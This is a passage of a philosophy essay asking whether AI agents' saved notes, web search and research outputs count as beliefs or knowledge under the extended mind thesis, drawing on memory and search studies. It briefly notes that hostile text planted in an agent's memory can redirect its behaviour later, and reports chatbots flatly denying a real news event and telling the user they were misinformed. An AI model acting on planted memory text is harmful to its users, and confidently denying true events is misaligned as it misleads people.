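Otto wrote his own notebook, whereas Digital Andy could only read a database that other people had compiled from Clark's publications. Many AI assistants now write their own notes too, saving them in one conversation and reading them in later ones. It is therefore worth asking whether they meet Clark and Chalmers's fourth condition, past endorsement, which Otto met by consciously accepting what he wrote down.

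### From a remark to an answer

*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) tested a memory system modelled on Mem0, which other researchers described in 2025. The paper's instructions to the model include the sample fact that Alice adopted a golden retriever named Max in March. Suppose Alice mentions this in a conversation and someone asks weeks later what her dog is called.

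1. After the session, software sends the conversation to a language model with instructions to extract every important fact, preference, plan and opinion. The model returns short statements that make sense on their own, including the one about Max.
2. The software finds the existing notes most similar to each statement. The model then chooses whether to add the statement as a new note, use it to update an old one, or do nothing because the store already contains it.
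3. When the question arrives weeks later, the software fetches the five notes whose vectors are nearest to the question's vector.
4. It puts them in the context with the question. The instructions tell the model to answer from these memories and, if they are insufficient, to say so but still try.

The models in *Memory in the Loop* decide for themselves when to save a note by calling a "remember" tool. In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent keeps temporary notes while it works on a task. When the task ends, a model reads them in a single call and adds anything of lasting use, such as the user's preferences, to a permanent file.

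*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes them with a pair of equations. Without the terms for goals and rewards, they amount to

$$a_t=\pi_\theta\big(x_t,\,R(N_t,x_t)\big),\qquad N_{t+1}=W(N_t,x_t,a_t,o_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $N_t$ is the store of notes. The read function $R$ selects notes relevant to the input. The policy $\pi_\theta$, usually a language model with weights $\theta$, produces an action $a_t$, such as a reply. The write function $W$ then produces the next store from the old one, the input, the action and any feedback $o_t$ from the environment. The weights have no time index because they stay the same.

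Digital Andy had nothing like the second equation. An agent's own replies help determine what it reads later, so one bad note can affect its behaviour for many steps, as the survey warns.

### Does writing a note amount to endorsing it?

The note about Max is in the store because the system processed a conversation with Alice. It is unclear whether anything in the system accepted the statement as true. The extraction prompt doesn't instruct the model to judge this. It instructs the model to extract everything of importance and includes the warning that "missing a fact means it's lost forever". In the next step, the model can add a note, update one or do nothing, with no option to reject a statement as false. The model may still leave out an obvious joke, but the procedure is closer to recording what was said than to deciding whether it is true.

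People accept most of what their friends tell them without weighing it. Inga heard about the exhibition from a friend, and nobody doubts that she believed it. This is a fair reply to anyone who requires deliberation, but the condition requires conscious acceptance, and nobody has shown that a model writing a summary consciously accepts anything. A model that calls a "remember" tool at least selects what to save, although *Memory in the Loop* instructed its model to store every lasting fact.

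The answer also depends on what counts as the knower. One run of the model extracts the fact and another answers the question, each with its own context. If the knower is the model together with its context, one short-lived knower wrote the note and another reads it, so the reader never endorsed it. If the knower is the deployed system, which includes both runs, it is reading its own note. The deployed system therefore has the best claim to meet the condition.

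A user's edit raises a different problem. Suppose Alice opens the list of saved notes and changes "March" to "April". If the software passes her correction to the model, which then updates the note, the system learns the new date from Alice much as it learned the old one. If her edit changes the file directly, no part of the system has accepted the new date before it next reads the note. Yet Alice knows when she got her dog, so the edited note is better grounded than the original, even though the system endorsed the original and not the edit.

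*Memento's Revenge*, Clark's later defence of the extended mind, lists only three conditions and leaves out past endorsement. Replying to an objection about how children come to use their own memories, Clark says that a resource's current role matters, not its history. On that view, it doesn't matter whether the system wrote the note itself, an automatic summariser wrote it, or a user edited it. This removes the main reason for thinking that agent memory is closer than a document database to Otto's notebook, which was that the system wrote the notes itself. Anyone who wants to keep that reason has to keep a condition that automatic summaries may fail.

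### When the model changes and the notes stay

Written notes can outlast the model that wrote them. *Rosetta Memory* (2026) proposes a memory design for agents that run on different language models. If a company replaces its assistant's model but keeps the notes, $\theta$ changes while $N_t$ stays the same. This is the reverse of Otto's situation, since he stays the same and could replace his notebook.

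If the knower is the bare model, the new model has inherited another model's notes, as a doctor inherits a predecessor's files. It may have good reason to trust them, but it never endorsed them. If the knower is the deployed system, the case for continuity is stronger. Clark and Chalmers held that the information in Otto's notebook is a central part of his identity, and that denying this would reduce the self to whatever is in mind at the moment. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) similarly defines an agent's memory as state that belongs to its continuing identity. By that standard, the agent that answers in June can be the same one that learned about Max in March.

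Memory alone can't determine identity, however, because the company could also load the notes into two new systems, and each would have an equal claim to be the old agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction* raises the question of which of two copies would be the original but doesn't answer it.

Even if the agent survives the replacement of its model, it may lose some of its beliefs. Given a note that Alice "prefers quiet places", one model might suggest a library café and another a cottage in the hills. If a note counts as a belief because of how it guides action, a new model can change what the system believes without anyone editing the note. This is less likely for a note that records a dog's name, which leaves less room for interpretation.

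### How often the agent finds the right note

Otto can't read his notebook in the shower, but Clark and Chalmers thought his access was good enough because the information is easily available in most situations where he needs it. Memory experiments give some idea of how close current agents come to that standard.

Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5-mini answer 1,540 questions about ten conversations of about 600 turns each. They compared storing the extracted facts with storing short pieces of the raw conversation or one summary per session. They also compared searching by vectors, by shared keywords, and by both, with a second model choosing the best five results. Each cell gives the share of correct answers and, in brackets, the share of questions for which the system failed to give GPT-5-mini enough information.

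| What the system stored | Vectors | Keywords | Both, then a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw conversation | 77.9% (15.8%) | 59.2% (35.3%) | 81.1% (11.4%) |
| Extracted facts | 72.2% (21.2%) | 49.4% (46.3%) | 77.3% (15.1%) |
| Session summaries | 70.1% (20.4%) | 62.7% (29.8%) | 73.3% (18.2%) |

With vector search, the system that saved the note about Max failed to give the model the information it needed on about one question in five, either because the extraction step had lost the detail or because the search missed it. Failures to use the notes were less common. In all nine combinations, the model had at least one relevant note but still answered wrongly on only 4 to 8 per cent of questions. With every search method, storing the raw conversation gave better results than extracting facts from it, so the extraction step, which looks most like forming a belief, did not make the system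 more accurate.

Yuan and colleagues also had the model answer every question without notes. With extracted facts and vector search, the notes improved the answer on 70.4 per cent of questions. Smart and colleagues had no comparably systematic evidence that Digital Andy's database affected its answers. The redundancy problem hardly arises in Yuan and colleagues' study, because a model's weights are unlikely to contain private details such as the name of someone's dog. But the study covers only one model and one set of conversations, and language models graded the answers.

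*Memory in the Loop* reports a much smaller experiment that shows more precisely why notes go missing. A user planning a trip states five lasting requirements, such as being vegetarian, then asks the model to list them at the end of a six-turn conversation. The model can see only the last four messages. Four models, from gpt-5-nano to gpt-5.5, did this five times each. Without notes, they recalled none of the requirements in any run, even when the instructions explained that earlier messages would disappear. With tools for saving and searching notes, they recalled 3.6 to 4.8 on average.

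The store had kept all 244 notes the models wrote. The models could not see their earlier saves, so they saved some requirements again in other words, up to four times. They then searched the store just once, when the user asked for the list, and the search returned at most eight notes. Duplicates filled some of the places and pushed other requirements out. When the researchers added software that silently skipped near-duplicates, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0. (A model told to repeat all the requirements in every reply also got five out of five, so a task this small does not need a store.)

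In all twenty runs with the original tools, the final list contained exactly the requirements that the search had returned. The models used everything they retrieved, but they consulted the notes too rarely. The paper interprets the missing requirements as a failure of automatic endorsement, but Clark and Chalmers's condition concerns information that Otto has already retrieved.

It is unclear whether these success rates are high enough, since Clark and Chalmers set no threshold and people forget things too. One remedy is to search several times. In *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a model search unedited chat logs in up to four rounds, changing its keywords as it went. The model averaged 58.2 per cent over six tests, compared with 53.2 per cent for the best system that had organised the logs in advance. In *MemRetriever*, Jiang, Li and Li (2026) train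 a separate model to conduct such searches and to stop when it has enough evidence. Repeated searching makes access more reliable but less direct. As with Lucy's poorly connected memory, it helps the case for belief only if the search usually succeeds.

Another remedy is to keep everything in the context. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on records of agents browsing websites, writing software and playing games. Many did worse than a model that had the whole history in its context, because they lost details when they compressed the history, or their similarity search missed them.

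### Entries that someone else inserted

Clark and Chalmers left open whether Otto believes an entry that someone else has put in his notebook. He meets their first three conditions for belief, because he trusts the entry and acts on it as he would on any other, but he fails the fourth because he never accepted it. They thought Inga could acquire a belief if someone tampered with her memory, and it is hard to see why Otto couldn't acquire one through his notebook. This favours requiring only the first three conditions.

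The philosopher Kim Sterelny objected that notebooks, unlike brains, are in a public space where other people can sabotage them, so we have reason to check what we read there. Clark replied that Otto does not check, and that if he noticed tampering and became cautious, the notebook would stop being part of his mind. A source functions more like the inside of a mind when its user guards less against deception in it.

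*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* points out that hostile text in an agent's memory can redirect its behaviour long after the agent encountered it. Builders therefore have good reason to make agents check their notes. By Clark's standard, however, notes that an agent checks every time it reads them no longer count as its beliefs. Checking statements before saving them avoids this problem, because the agent can then trust what it reads, but it does not protect against someone who alters the notes afterwards.

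### Is an unread note a belief?

The assistant arguably believes that Alice has a dog even between conversations, because its note about Max is like any standing belief that its owner isn't currently using. If the assistant mentions Max whenever Alice asks about holidays, over many months, "it believes she has a dog" is a short and useful explanation.

Agent memory also avoids one criticism of Otto's notebook. Popple (2026) argues in *The Write Kind of Memory* that human memory reconstructs and regulates what it holds, whereas a notebook does not. Clark concedes that Otto's entries don't change while stored, but he thinks this doesn't matter as long as they guide Otto once he reads them. An agent's write function can merge notes, resolve contradictions and delete outdated information, so its store is more like human memory in this respect than a notebook is.

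The case against counting the notes as beliefs is that they affect behaviour through explicit retrieval rather than changes to the weights, as *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) states formally. A belief usually affects how someone handles many subjects. If Alice asked for help finding a flat to rent, a friend who believed she had a dog would probably ask whether the landlord allowed pets. An assistant that searches for notes similar to "flats to rent" may fetch her budget and her commute but not the note about her dog, Max. People also miss such connections, but the friend could make this one without anyone mentioning dogs, whereas the assistant can make it only if the search returns the note.

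A sceptic could go further and say that only occurrent beliefs are real. Clark and Chalmers granted that this might be the most consistent way to deny that Otto has the belief, but it would also mean denying that Inga has hers.

The strength of the objection depends on how notes reach the model's context. If software loads a short file of notes into every context, the note about Max can affect the advice about flats, and it is reasonable to call that note a standing belief of the deployed system. If the note is one of thousands and each search returns only five, the system is at most disposed to answer certain questions about Alice's dog.

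### Forgetting and changing its mind

If a belief depends on what the system is disposed to do, the system can forget something without losing the text. Deleting the note about Max would be forgetting, but so would adding so many similar notes that no ordinary question retrieved it. In the second case the system might recall the dog when someone worded the question differently, much as people recover a name after a hint. A detail that the extraction step left out is different, because the store never held it.

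A lasting change of mind requires the system to replace the old note or stop relying on it. If Alice says in June that Max now lives with her sister, the model can use this for the rest of the conversation. But if nothing updates the store, the assistant may treat Max as her dog again the next day. *MoM* (2026) describes a system that withholds a relevant note when newer evidence contradicts or supersedes it. Duplicate notes make a lasting change harder, because an update to one copy can leave the others in place.

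A real change of mind should also affect conclusions that depend on the changed fact. A person who could report Alice's news about Max but kept planning around a dog in her flat would not have fully taken it in. In two of their tests, Li and colleagues gave a system several versions of a fact and asked for an answer based on the current one. It was right 62.7 per cent of the time when the question needed a single fact, but only 8.8 per cent when it had to combine several. The model was GPT-4o-mini, which is now old, so newer models may well do better.

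The AGM theory, logicians' standard account of how to revise beliefs, describes how to accept a new statement while giving up as little as possible of what one believed before. It applies to sets of explicit statements. But *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction* observes that an agent's beliefs may be spread over notes, summaries, retrieved text and weights, and that only some of these are statements the system could find and delete.

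## Chatbots that could have searched the news and did not

An agent's notes contain information that the system has already processed, but a chatbot with a search engine can also reach millions of web pages that no part of it has ever read. Counting the chatbot as knowing what is on those pages would be a case of cognitive bloat, and a test from January 2026 shows how strange the result would be.

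On 3 January, United States forces attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity replied that no credible reporting supported the question's premise and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". Both suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation might have confused the user. The AI critic Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right.

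The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, discussed the test in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Wired had called the errors expected behaviour, because the training data for the version of ChatGPT it used ended in September 2024. But when the Tow Center asked the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI probably hadn't retrained the model in two days, so old training data could not by itself explain the denial. The Tow Center instead blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search.

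Every major chatbot company advertised some way of fetching current information, including the makers of the two chatbots that denied the event. But chatbots don't search for every question, because searching uses computing power and slows the reply. Routing software triggers a search based on the question and its circumstances, and the companies do not disclose how it works. A Perplexity spokesman told Wired that the system had flagged the magazine's question as "likely fraud" and had therefore used fewer resources on it.

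Marcus found that the problem was gone a couple of hours after Wired's test and suspected that OpenAI had patched it. A patch could also explain the Tow Center's result, and so could the increase in news coverage by 5 January. Whichever explanation is right, reports of the capture were already online when Wired asked.

Republic World (2026), an Indian news site, ran its own test at about the same time and found a different kind of error. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity all confirmed the capture. ChatGPT drew on news articles about it but treated the reports as speculative, so it seems to have received the information without accepting it.

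### Restricted omniscience

If easy access to a reliable source is enough for knowledge, then ChatGPT knew that American forces had captured Maduro when it denied this. People sometimes deny things they know. Inga might insist that nobody had told her about an exhibition and then remember the conversation. Her case is different because somebody had told her, whereas no report of the capture had ever reached ChatGPT's model.

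Pedersen and Bjerring, in *All the (Many, Many) Things We Know*, show how the extended mind thesis can lead to this kind of cognitive bloat. They combine it with reliabilism, a popular theory on which knowledge is true belief that comes from a reliable process. Most people's standing beliefs formed long ago, so they also count a process that keeps a belief in place, and they call such a process reliable if most of the beliefs it sustains are true. Their argument has three steps:

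1. If someone has a true belief, extended or not, and a reliable process formed or sustains it, then that person knows it.
2. Someone has a true extended belief that a reliable process sustains.
3. Therefore, that person knows it.

Pedersen and Bjerring's main example is Lone, who spends a month copying information from encyclopedias, news reports and scientific journals into a document on her laptop. She consciously accepts each item as she pastes it in. She then uses the document every day and trusts whatever she finds there, so it meets all four of Clark and Chalmers's conditions. Ten minutes of copying is enough for her to know every capital city in the world. With a little more work she also knows the first 10,000 prime numbers and Copenhagen's average temperature in every month of the past century. They call this restricted omniscience, meaning complete or nearly complete knowledge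 of a fairly specific subject.

One could object that Lone will never look at most of the 10,000 primes again. They reply that Otto's notebook may also contain entries he never uses, and that what matters is how often he relies on the notebook as a whole. If so, a chatbot that searches often enough could believe what is on pages it never opens.

Without the condition of past endorsement, no copying is necessary. Lulu has a smartphone that gives her easy access to the Encyclopaedia Britannica, Reuters and *Nature*, and she trusts all three. By the three remaining conditions, she knows nearly every truth they contain. She would therefore have known of Maduro's capture as soon as Reuters published it, even if she was asleep. Rupert meant his example of Otto and directory assistance to make this kind of conclusion look absurd. Pedersen and Bjerring reply that anyone who accepts the extended mind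 thesis with only those three conditions is under pressure to accept the conclusion too.

They suggest that the concept of belief divides into extended and non-extended belief, and don't treat the result as a refutation. The two kinds have very different scopes but play the same role in explaining what people do. This division might make Lone's case easier to accept, because her document helps explain how she travels and what she answers in quizzes. It doesn't help with ChatGPT, because the news reports had no part in explaining its reply, which was what one would expect from a system that believed the opposite.

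Their account of reliability also limits knowledge less than it may seem to. Reliability in their sense depends on how much of the stored information is true, not on how often anyone retrieves it. An accurate encyclopedia is equally reliable in a locked room or on a desk. So only the conditions on use, access and endorsement can keep unread pages from counting as part of the mind.

### Can the conditions exclude the web?

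In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark explains the condition of constant use by saying that Otto won't answer that he "doesn't know" until he has looked in his notebook. ChatGPT went further than saying it didn't know, apparently without searching the web. By this standard, the web was not part of the system's memory for current events, so a defender of the extended mind can deny that ChatGPT knew of the capture. But then whether it knew depends on the routing software. The system would meet the condition as soon as OpenAI set every question to trigger a search.

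Clark himself excludes the web for another reason, holding that mobile access to Google fails the condition of automatic endorsement. But people differ in how critically they read search results. Clark and Chalmers allowed that the mind of someone skilled with computers, unusually reliant on them and trusting might extend to the Internet. The more gullible of two people with the same phone would then have more beliefs. If most of what the phone delivered was true, that person would also have more knowledge, at least for a reliabilist. Similarly, a chatbot that accepted every search result would come closer to knowing the whole web than one that compared its sources.

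Clark (2015), in *What "extended me" knows*, describes a related dilemma. The more a tool looks like part of someone's mind, the less it looks like something that person could use with skill or care, because people don't inspect the parts of their own minds. He proposes that the checking can happen below the level of awareness. In a chatbot, software could do this checking by discarding unreliable sources before the model read anything, and the model could then accept the rest without checking it. A careful system could therefore meet the condition of automatic endorsement, which makes that condition less useful for excluding the web.

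In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler gives a more radical answer. She agrees that Otto's notebook is as much a part of his mind as his standing beliefs are, but concludes that neither is part of it in the strict sense. She holds that only occurrent states are mental without qualification, and that standing beliefs are mental in a derivative sense because they can become occurrent or influence states that are.

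Gertler's first argument concerns Otto's twin, whose notebook puts the museum on 51st Street. Clark and Chalmers thought the entry directly affected where he walked. She points out that it affects him only by giving him an occurrent belief when he reads it. If he misread his own handwriting as "53rd", he would walk to 53rd Street, as Otto does. Changing the notebook doesn't change what he does unless it changes his occurrent beliefs. By this reasoning, ChatGPT had no belief that Maduro had been captured, because no report of the capture affected the model while it was answering.

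Gertler also argues that the four conditions are too permissive. She imagines Elsa, who found some of her beliefs unpleasant and agreed to let an evil demon choose her beliefs for her. The demon is always available, and Elsa accepts whatever it makes her think. The arrangement arguably meets all the conditions, yet if Elsa suspected that something outside her was controlling her thoughts, she would be right. In another case, Otto shares a notebook with his brother Ingo, so the two men share the very same beliefs, and neither has special access to his own. If chatbots shared the web in the same way, the overlap would be enormous. A chatbot that confirmed Maduro's capture and one that denied it could share a single belief that it had happened.

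These are serious problems for anyone who thinks the mind extends to whatever a person can easily access. But Gertler's solution removes Inga's standing belief as well as Otto's. A less drastic solution is to keep standing beliefs but deny that access alone can produce them.

### Knowing, being in a position to know, and being able to find out

Imagine three neighbours on the day of the raid. Ana has read that American forces captured Maduro. Ben has the same report open on his screen but is looking at the football scores beside it. Carla could find the report in a minute on the phone in her pocket. Only Ana knows about the capture. Ben is in a position to know, because he only has to look at the evidence in front of him, and Carla is able to find out. All three might give the right answer if someone asked and was willing to wait.

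A language model is in a position like Ben's when it has a report in its context but has not used it, and like Carla's when it has a search tool. In Wired's test, ChatGPT was at best able to find out about Maduro's capture. In Republic World's test, it was apparently in a position to know, since it had articles about the event, but it did not accept them, and knowledge requires belief. If such systems know anything, Claude and Google's chatbot could have known of the capture only after receiving the news from outside their weights.

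A faster search would not turn Carla's ability into knowledge. Cardiff University's *digital technology and cognitive scaffolding* describes the Internet as potentially making people's inquiries much more efficient, but they would still be inquiries. Clark could object that recalling an address is also a quick search. But Inga had already learned the address before she recalled it, while Carla has not yet learned anything about Maduro.

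This is a reason to keep some condition about the past, even though Clark prefers to do without one. The condition could require only that the knower had already taken in the information, not that they had consciously endorsed it. That would allow an agent's automatic notes to count as beliefs but exclude web pages the agent had never read. It would also explain why Lone's document is a better candidate than Lulu's phone.

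The weaker condition also has a difficulty. A search engine has already processed every page in its index, so if the index is part of the deployed system, the system may have taken in the report about Maduro before any user asked. The best reply is that indexing a page only makes it possible to find. A library's catalogue does the same for its books, and nobody thinks that cataloguing a book means believing what it says.

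### How often would it have to succeed?

Someone who rejects any condition about the past could propose a performance test instead. If a system nearly always produces a fact when it needs it, perhaps it already had the fact before then.

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a system searches in 60 per cent of the cases where it needs to. When it searches, it finds the right page 90 per cent of the time, and when it finds the page, it uses it correctly 95 per cent of the time. The chance that it delivers the fact by searching is

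$$0.60\times0.90\times0.95=0.513,$$

or about 51 per cent. If it always searched when necessary, the figure would rise to 85.5 per cent, so most of the failures come from the decision about when to search.

It would be odd to say that a system knew a fact beforehand if it had only an even chance of producing it. The claim is less odd at 85.5 per cent, because Inga could forget one address in seven and still know the others. But even a perfect score would not show that the system already had the information. A librarian who can always find any town's population within a minute doesn't know them all before she looks. The rate measures how good a system is at finding out, and a high rate makes the system easier to rely on.

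A system that finds half of the facts on average might always find the same half and never the rest, in which case someone who accepts extended knowledge could credit it with knowing the facts it finds. Or it might find each fact on about half of its attempts, depending on chance or on how the user words the question. It is then hard to credit the system with a settled belief about any of them.

In the 40 per cent of cases where the system in the invented example doesn't search, it could say that it isn't sure, or it could deny that the event happened. Which it does also matters, because a person who sometimes confirmed Maduro's capture and sometimes flatly denied it would not seem to know about it, however often they gave the right answer.

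### Do models search when they need to?

Developers often use written instructions to tell a model when to search. *FutureMind* (2026) includes a search tool description that tells the model to use the tool when its internal knowledge is insufficient, when the question concerns events after its training, or when it meets an unfamiliar term. Such instructions help only if the model can detect that its knowledge is insufficient. A model trained on text from before January 2026 has plenty of information about Maduro as president, and nothing in its weights indicates that this information is out of date.

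Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested this decision directly. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions from news articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training, and 200 general questions that the models could answer from their weights. One news question was which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November. Every question had a "not enough information" option. They gave five commercial models their makers' own search tools, but faults in the test software made the data on when two of the models searched unreliable. The table shows how often each of the other three searched. In the table, a time cue is a word or number such as "recent" or "2025".

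| Model | General questions | News questions with a time cue | News questions without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 34% | 2% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast clearly distinguished the two kinds of question, but they responded partly to the wording and searched less when nothing in the question suggested a date. A user who asks whether the United States has captured Maduro may give no such hint.

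Mistral Small did not search on 152 news questions, and it chose "not enough information" on 90 of them. When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39. It often behaved as if it had noticed that it lacked the answer, yet it did not use a tool that would probably have supplied it. Pathirage and Srijomkwan caution that it may just tend to abstain. Still, the result suggests that recognising a gap and acting on it are separate abilities, and being able to find an answer is of little use to a model that does not act on the gap.

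The comparison between products is not entirely fair. The test software gave Mistral Small and Grok 4 Fast an instruction to search only for current information or obscure facts, but by mistake did not give it to GPT-5 mini. Each model also answered each question only once, and some questions were easy to guess.

In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) reports experiments from August 2026 on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 288 questions about facts that had changed since the models' training, such as who currently runs a company, the models searched between 87.5 and 93.9 per cent of the time and got every answer wrong when they didn't. The questions asked for current information, which is the kind of cue that prompts a search.

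A second set of 783 questions concerned older facts, which the models might or might not have in their weights. Here the time cues could not do the work, because every question referred to the past. GPT-5-mini skipped the search on 176 of them and was right on 94 per cent. On the 607 where it chose to search, it had been right on only 40 per cent when Kale switched search off. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar difference, 79 per cent against 36. So both models tended to search where their own memory was poor, which is better evidence of self-assessment than a response to the word "current". (The counts for the two larger models don't fit the overall accuracy that the paper gives for them, so the same comparison isn't possible.)

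These results don't show how a model decides whether to search. It might assess its own memory, or it might respond to features of a question that usually go with poor memory, such as an obscure name. *AdaSearch* (2025) looks for more direct evidence by having another model read a search agent's written reasoning and check whether the agent explicitly considers if its own knowledge is sufficient. Such reasoning would be some evidence of self-assessment, though a model could assess its memory without writing about it.

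Wired's test may also make chatbots seem worse at handling breaking news than they are. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on same-day BBC stories in February. The best four answered more than 90 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, according to *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*.

The simplest way to prevent another denial like ChatGPT's would be to search for every question, as Digital Andy did with its database. Besides taking more time and money, this might make a chatbot more likely to give details of an invasion that never took place. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) finds that searching makes models more accurate on questions that have an answer but worse at declining questions that don't, such as those with a false premise. The problem is greatest in models built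 for extended reasoning, when search results are poor, and in long conversations, where one unnecessary search tends to lead to more.

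## Credit for an enzyme discovery made with an AI

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found, in DNA databases, an enzyme that nobody seemed to have described. A biologist at the University of Copenhagen then said that his team had found it years earlier and had shared the work with Claude. The dispute matters for more than reputations, because on one influential theory a person knows something only if she deserves credit for getting it right.

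### What each side says happened

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude, with "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists, had "autonomously discovered" a system built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The system occurs in viruses that infect bacteria, where the enzyme's gene lies beside a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA sequences. The row resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Reuters used the weaker "helped discover" in its headline, which is preserved in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026).

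The Czech site SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* describes the search. Anthropic's scientists set almost 950 agents, running Claude Mythos 5, to look for new reverse transcriptase systems among 1.94 billion clusters of similar proteins. The instructions suggested undescribed partner genes as a clue but did not mention repeats. Over 21 hours the agents narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20. During the search, a supervising agent sent another to inspect the DNA just in front of an unusual group of these genes. The second agent read the DNA as plain text, in the letters A, C, G and T, and noticed the repeats. It counted them, measured the gaps, checked the literature and wrote a report for people to review.

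According to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026), biologists had already identified the enzyme in a virus genome published in 2021, but Anthropic's study found no mention there of the repeats or the partner gene. People led the later analysis and did all the laboratory experiments. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does for the virus.

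The Copenhagen biologist, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He told elDiarioAR (*Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*) that his team had identified the same sequences in 2022 and called them "jumbotrons", but had not published them. Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, his laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators.

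Mestre offers two explanations in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN story on Scripps News. Either the model learned about his work through training, or the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. He finds the second more plausible, and says "I cannot demonstrate that" about the suggestion that Anthropic took his work deliberately. He also told the Turkish newspaper Sabah that the prompt was narrow and that experts had prepared the data beforehand (*Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası*, 2026).

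The first explanation can be right only if Mestre's files somehow reached Anthropic's agents, and there is no public evidence that they did. Showing Claude a thesis doesn't change its weights, so the thesis would have had to enter the training data later or reach the agents in some other way.

Infobae reports that Anthropic ran the search ten more times with the same system and instructions, and no run found the repeats. This is some evidence against both explanations. If the model had learned about jumbotrons in training, or if the prompt and data had steered the agents towards them, some of those runs should probably have found them too. But the evidence isn't decisive, because the model might have learned too little about them for it to help in most runs, and Anthropic did the reruns itself.

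| Contributor | Contribution | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Noticed the repeats in the raw DNA and judged them worth reporting | Whether its training included Mestre's unpublished work |
| Databases and tools | Supplied the sequences, the analysis programs and the literature search | How far experts had narrowed the data beforehand |
| Earlier findings | The enzyme, known since 2021 | Whether the jumbotron research played any part |
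| People at Anthropic | Chose the enzyme family, wrote the instructions, led the follow-up and ran the experiments | How much they already knew and how closely they directed the search |

### Knowledge as success through ability

Virtue epistemology is a theory of what makes a true belief knowledge. Its defenders, including Ernest Sosa and John Greco, hold that someone knows something when she believes the truth because of her own cognitive ability, such as good eyesight or careful reasoning. Sosa compares belief to an archer's shot. If one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and a second blows it back, the arrow hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill. The man who mistakes a dog for a sheep is in the same position, because his eyesight doesn't explain why his belief is true.

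If "because" is read strictly, the success must be creditable mainly to the knower's ability, which seems to exclude a good deal of ordinary knowledge. In Jennifer Lackey's example, a visitor to Chicago asks a stranger the way to a famous tower. She comes to know where it is, though her success is due mostly to the stranger. Duncan Pritchard therefore prefers a weaker condition, on which the success need only be creditable to the knower to a significant degree.

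Pritchard argued in *Cognitive Ability and the Extended Cognition Thesis* (2010) that the weaker condition also allows abilities that include a device, provided the device is properly integrated into the person's "cognitive character", the settled set of abilities she forms beliefs with. According to Orestis Palermos's *Knowledge and Cognitive Integration* (2014), a tool is integrated in this way and becomes part of an ability when person and tool keep affecting each other, as when someone turns a telescope, sees the image change and turns it again. The person doesn't need a theory of why the telescope works. It is enough that the process is connected to the rest of her thinking, so that she would respond if something went wrong.

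Palermos's criterion suits AI agents better than Clark and Chalmers's conditions because it doesn't require the agent to trust the tool without question. An agent that runs a program, reads the output and uses it to choose its next command is in the kind of loop the criterion requires. Digital Andy's model wasn't in such a loop, because it received its passages once and then answered.

### The broken thermometer

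In *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (2012), Pritchard uses the case of Temp to argue that knowledge requires ability, even when a belief is reliably true. Temp judges the temperature of a room by reading a thermometer. The thermometer is broken and its readings fluctuate at random, but whenever Temp looks at it, a hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room matches the reading.

Temp's beliefs are always true, and with the helper in place they could not easily be false. Still, he doesn't seem to know the temperature. Pritchard argues that the match between belief and fact runs in the wrong direction, because the helper changes the room's temperature to fit the thermometer, when the reading should depend on the room. The case is meant to show that even very high, non-accidental reliability isn't enough for knowledge.

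A reliabilist can reply that Temp's method is reading a broken thermometer, which is unreliable almost anywhere else, and that the helper is a feature of one odd room. This explains the verdict without mentioning ability, but it works only if we have a principled way to exclude the helper from the method. If the helper worked in every room Temp ever entered, Temp would still be no better at detecting temperature.

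Someone who accepts extended abilities could instead count Temp, thermometer and helper as one system with a perfect record. Pritchard's integration requirement rules this out, since Temp doesn't know the helper exists and couldn't respond if the helper left. Even if he did know, the larger system's ability would be to control temperatures, not to find out what they are. The same could happen with software if an assistant read meeting times from a corrupted calendar and another program quietly moved each meeting to the time the assistant had announced. The assistant would never give a wrong time, so an accuracy test would not detect the fault.

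### The baggage inspector

Temp succeeds without ability and so lacks knowledge. Krist Vaesen looked for the reverse, knowledge without credit. *Knowledge without credit, exhibit 4* (2011) describes Sissi, an experienced airport baggage inspector. Inspectors who rarely see a real threat stop paying attention, so her new scanner occasionally projects images of fictional ones. One day she spots a bomb that she would have missed with her old equipment.

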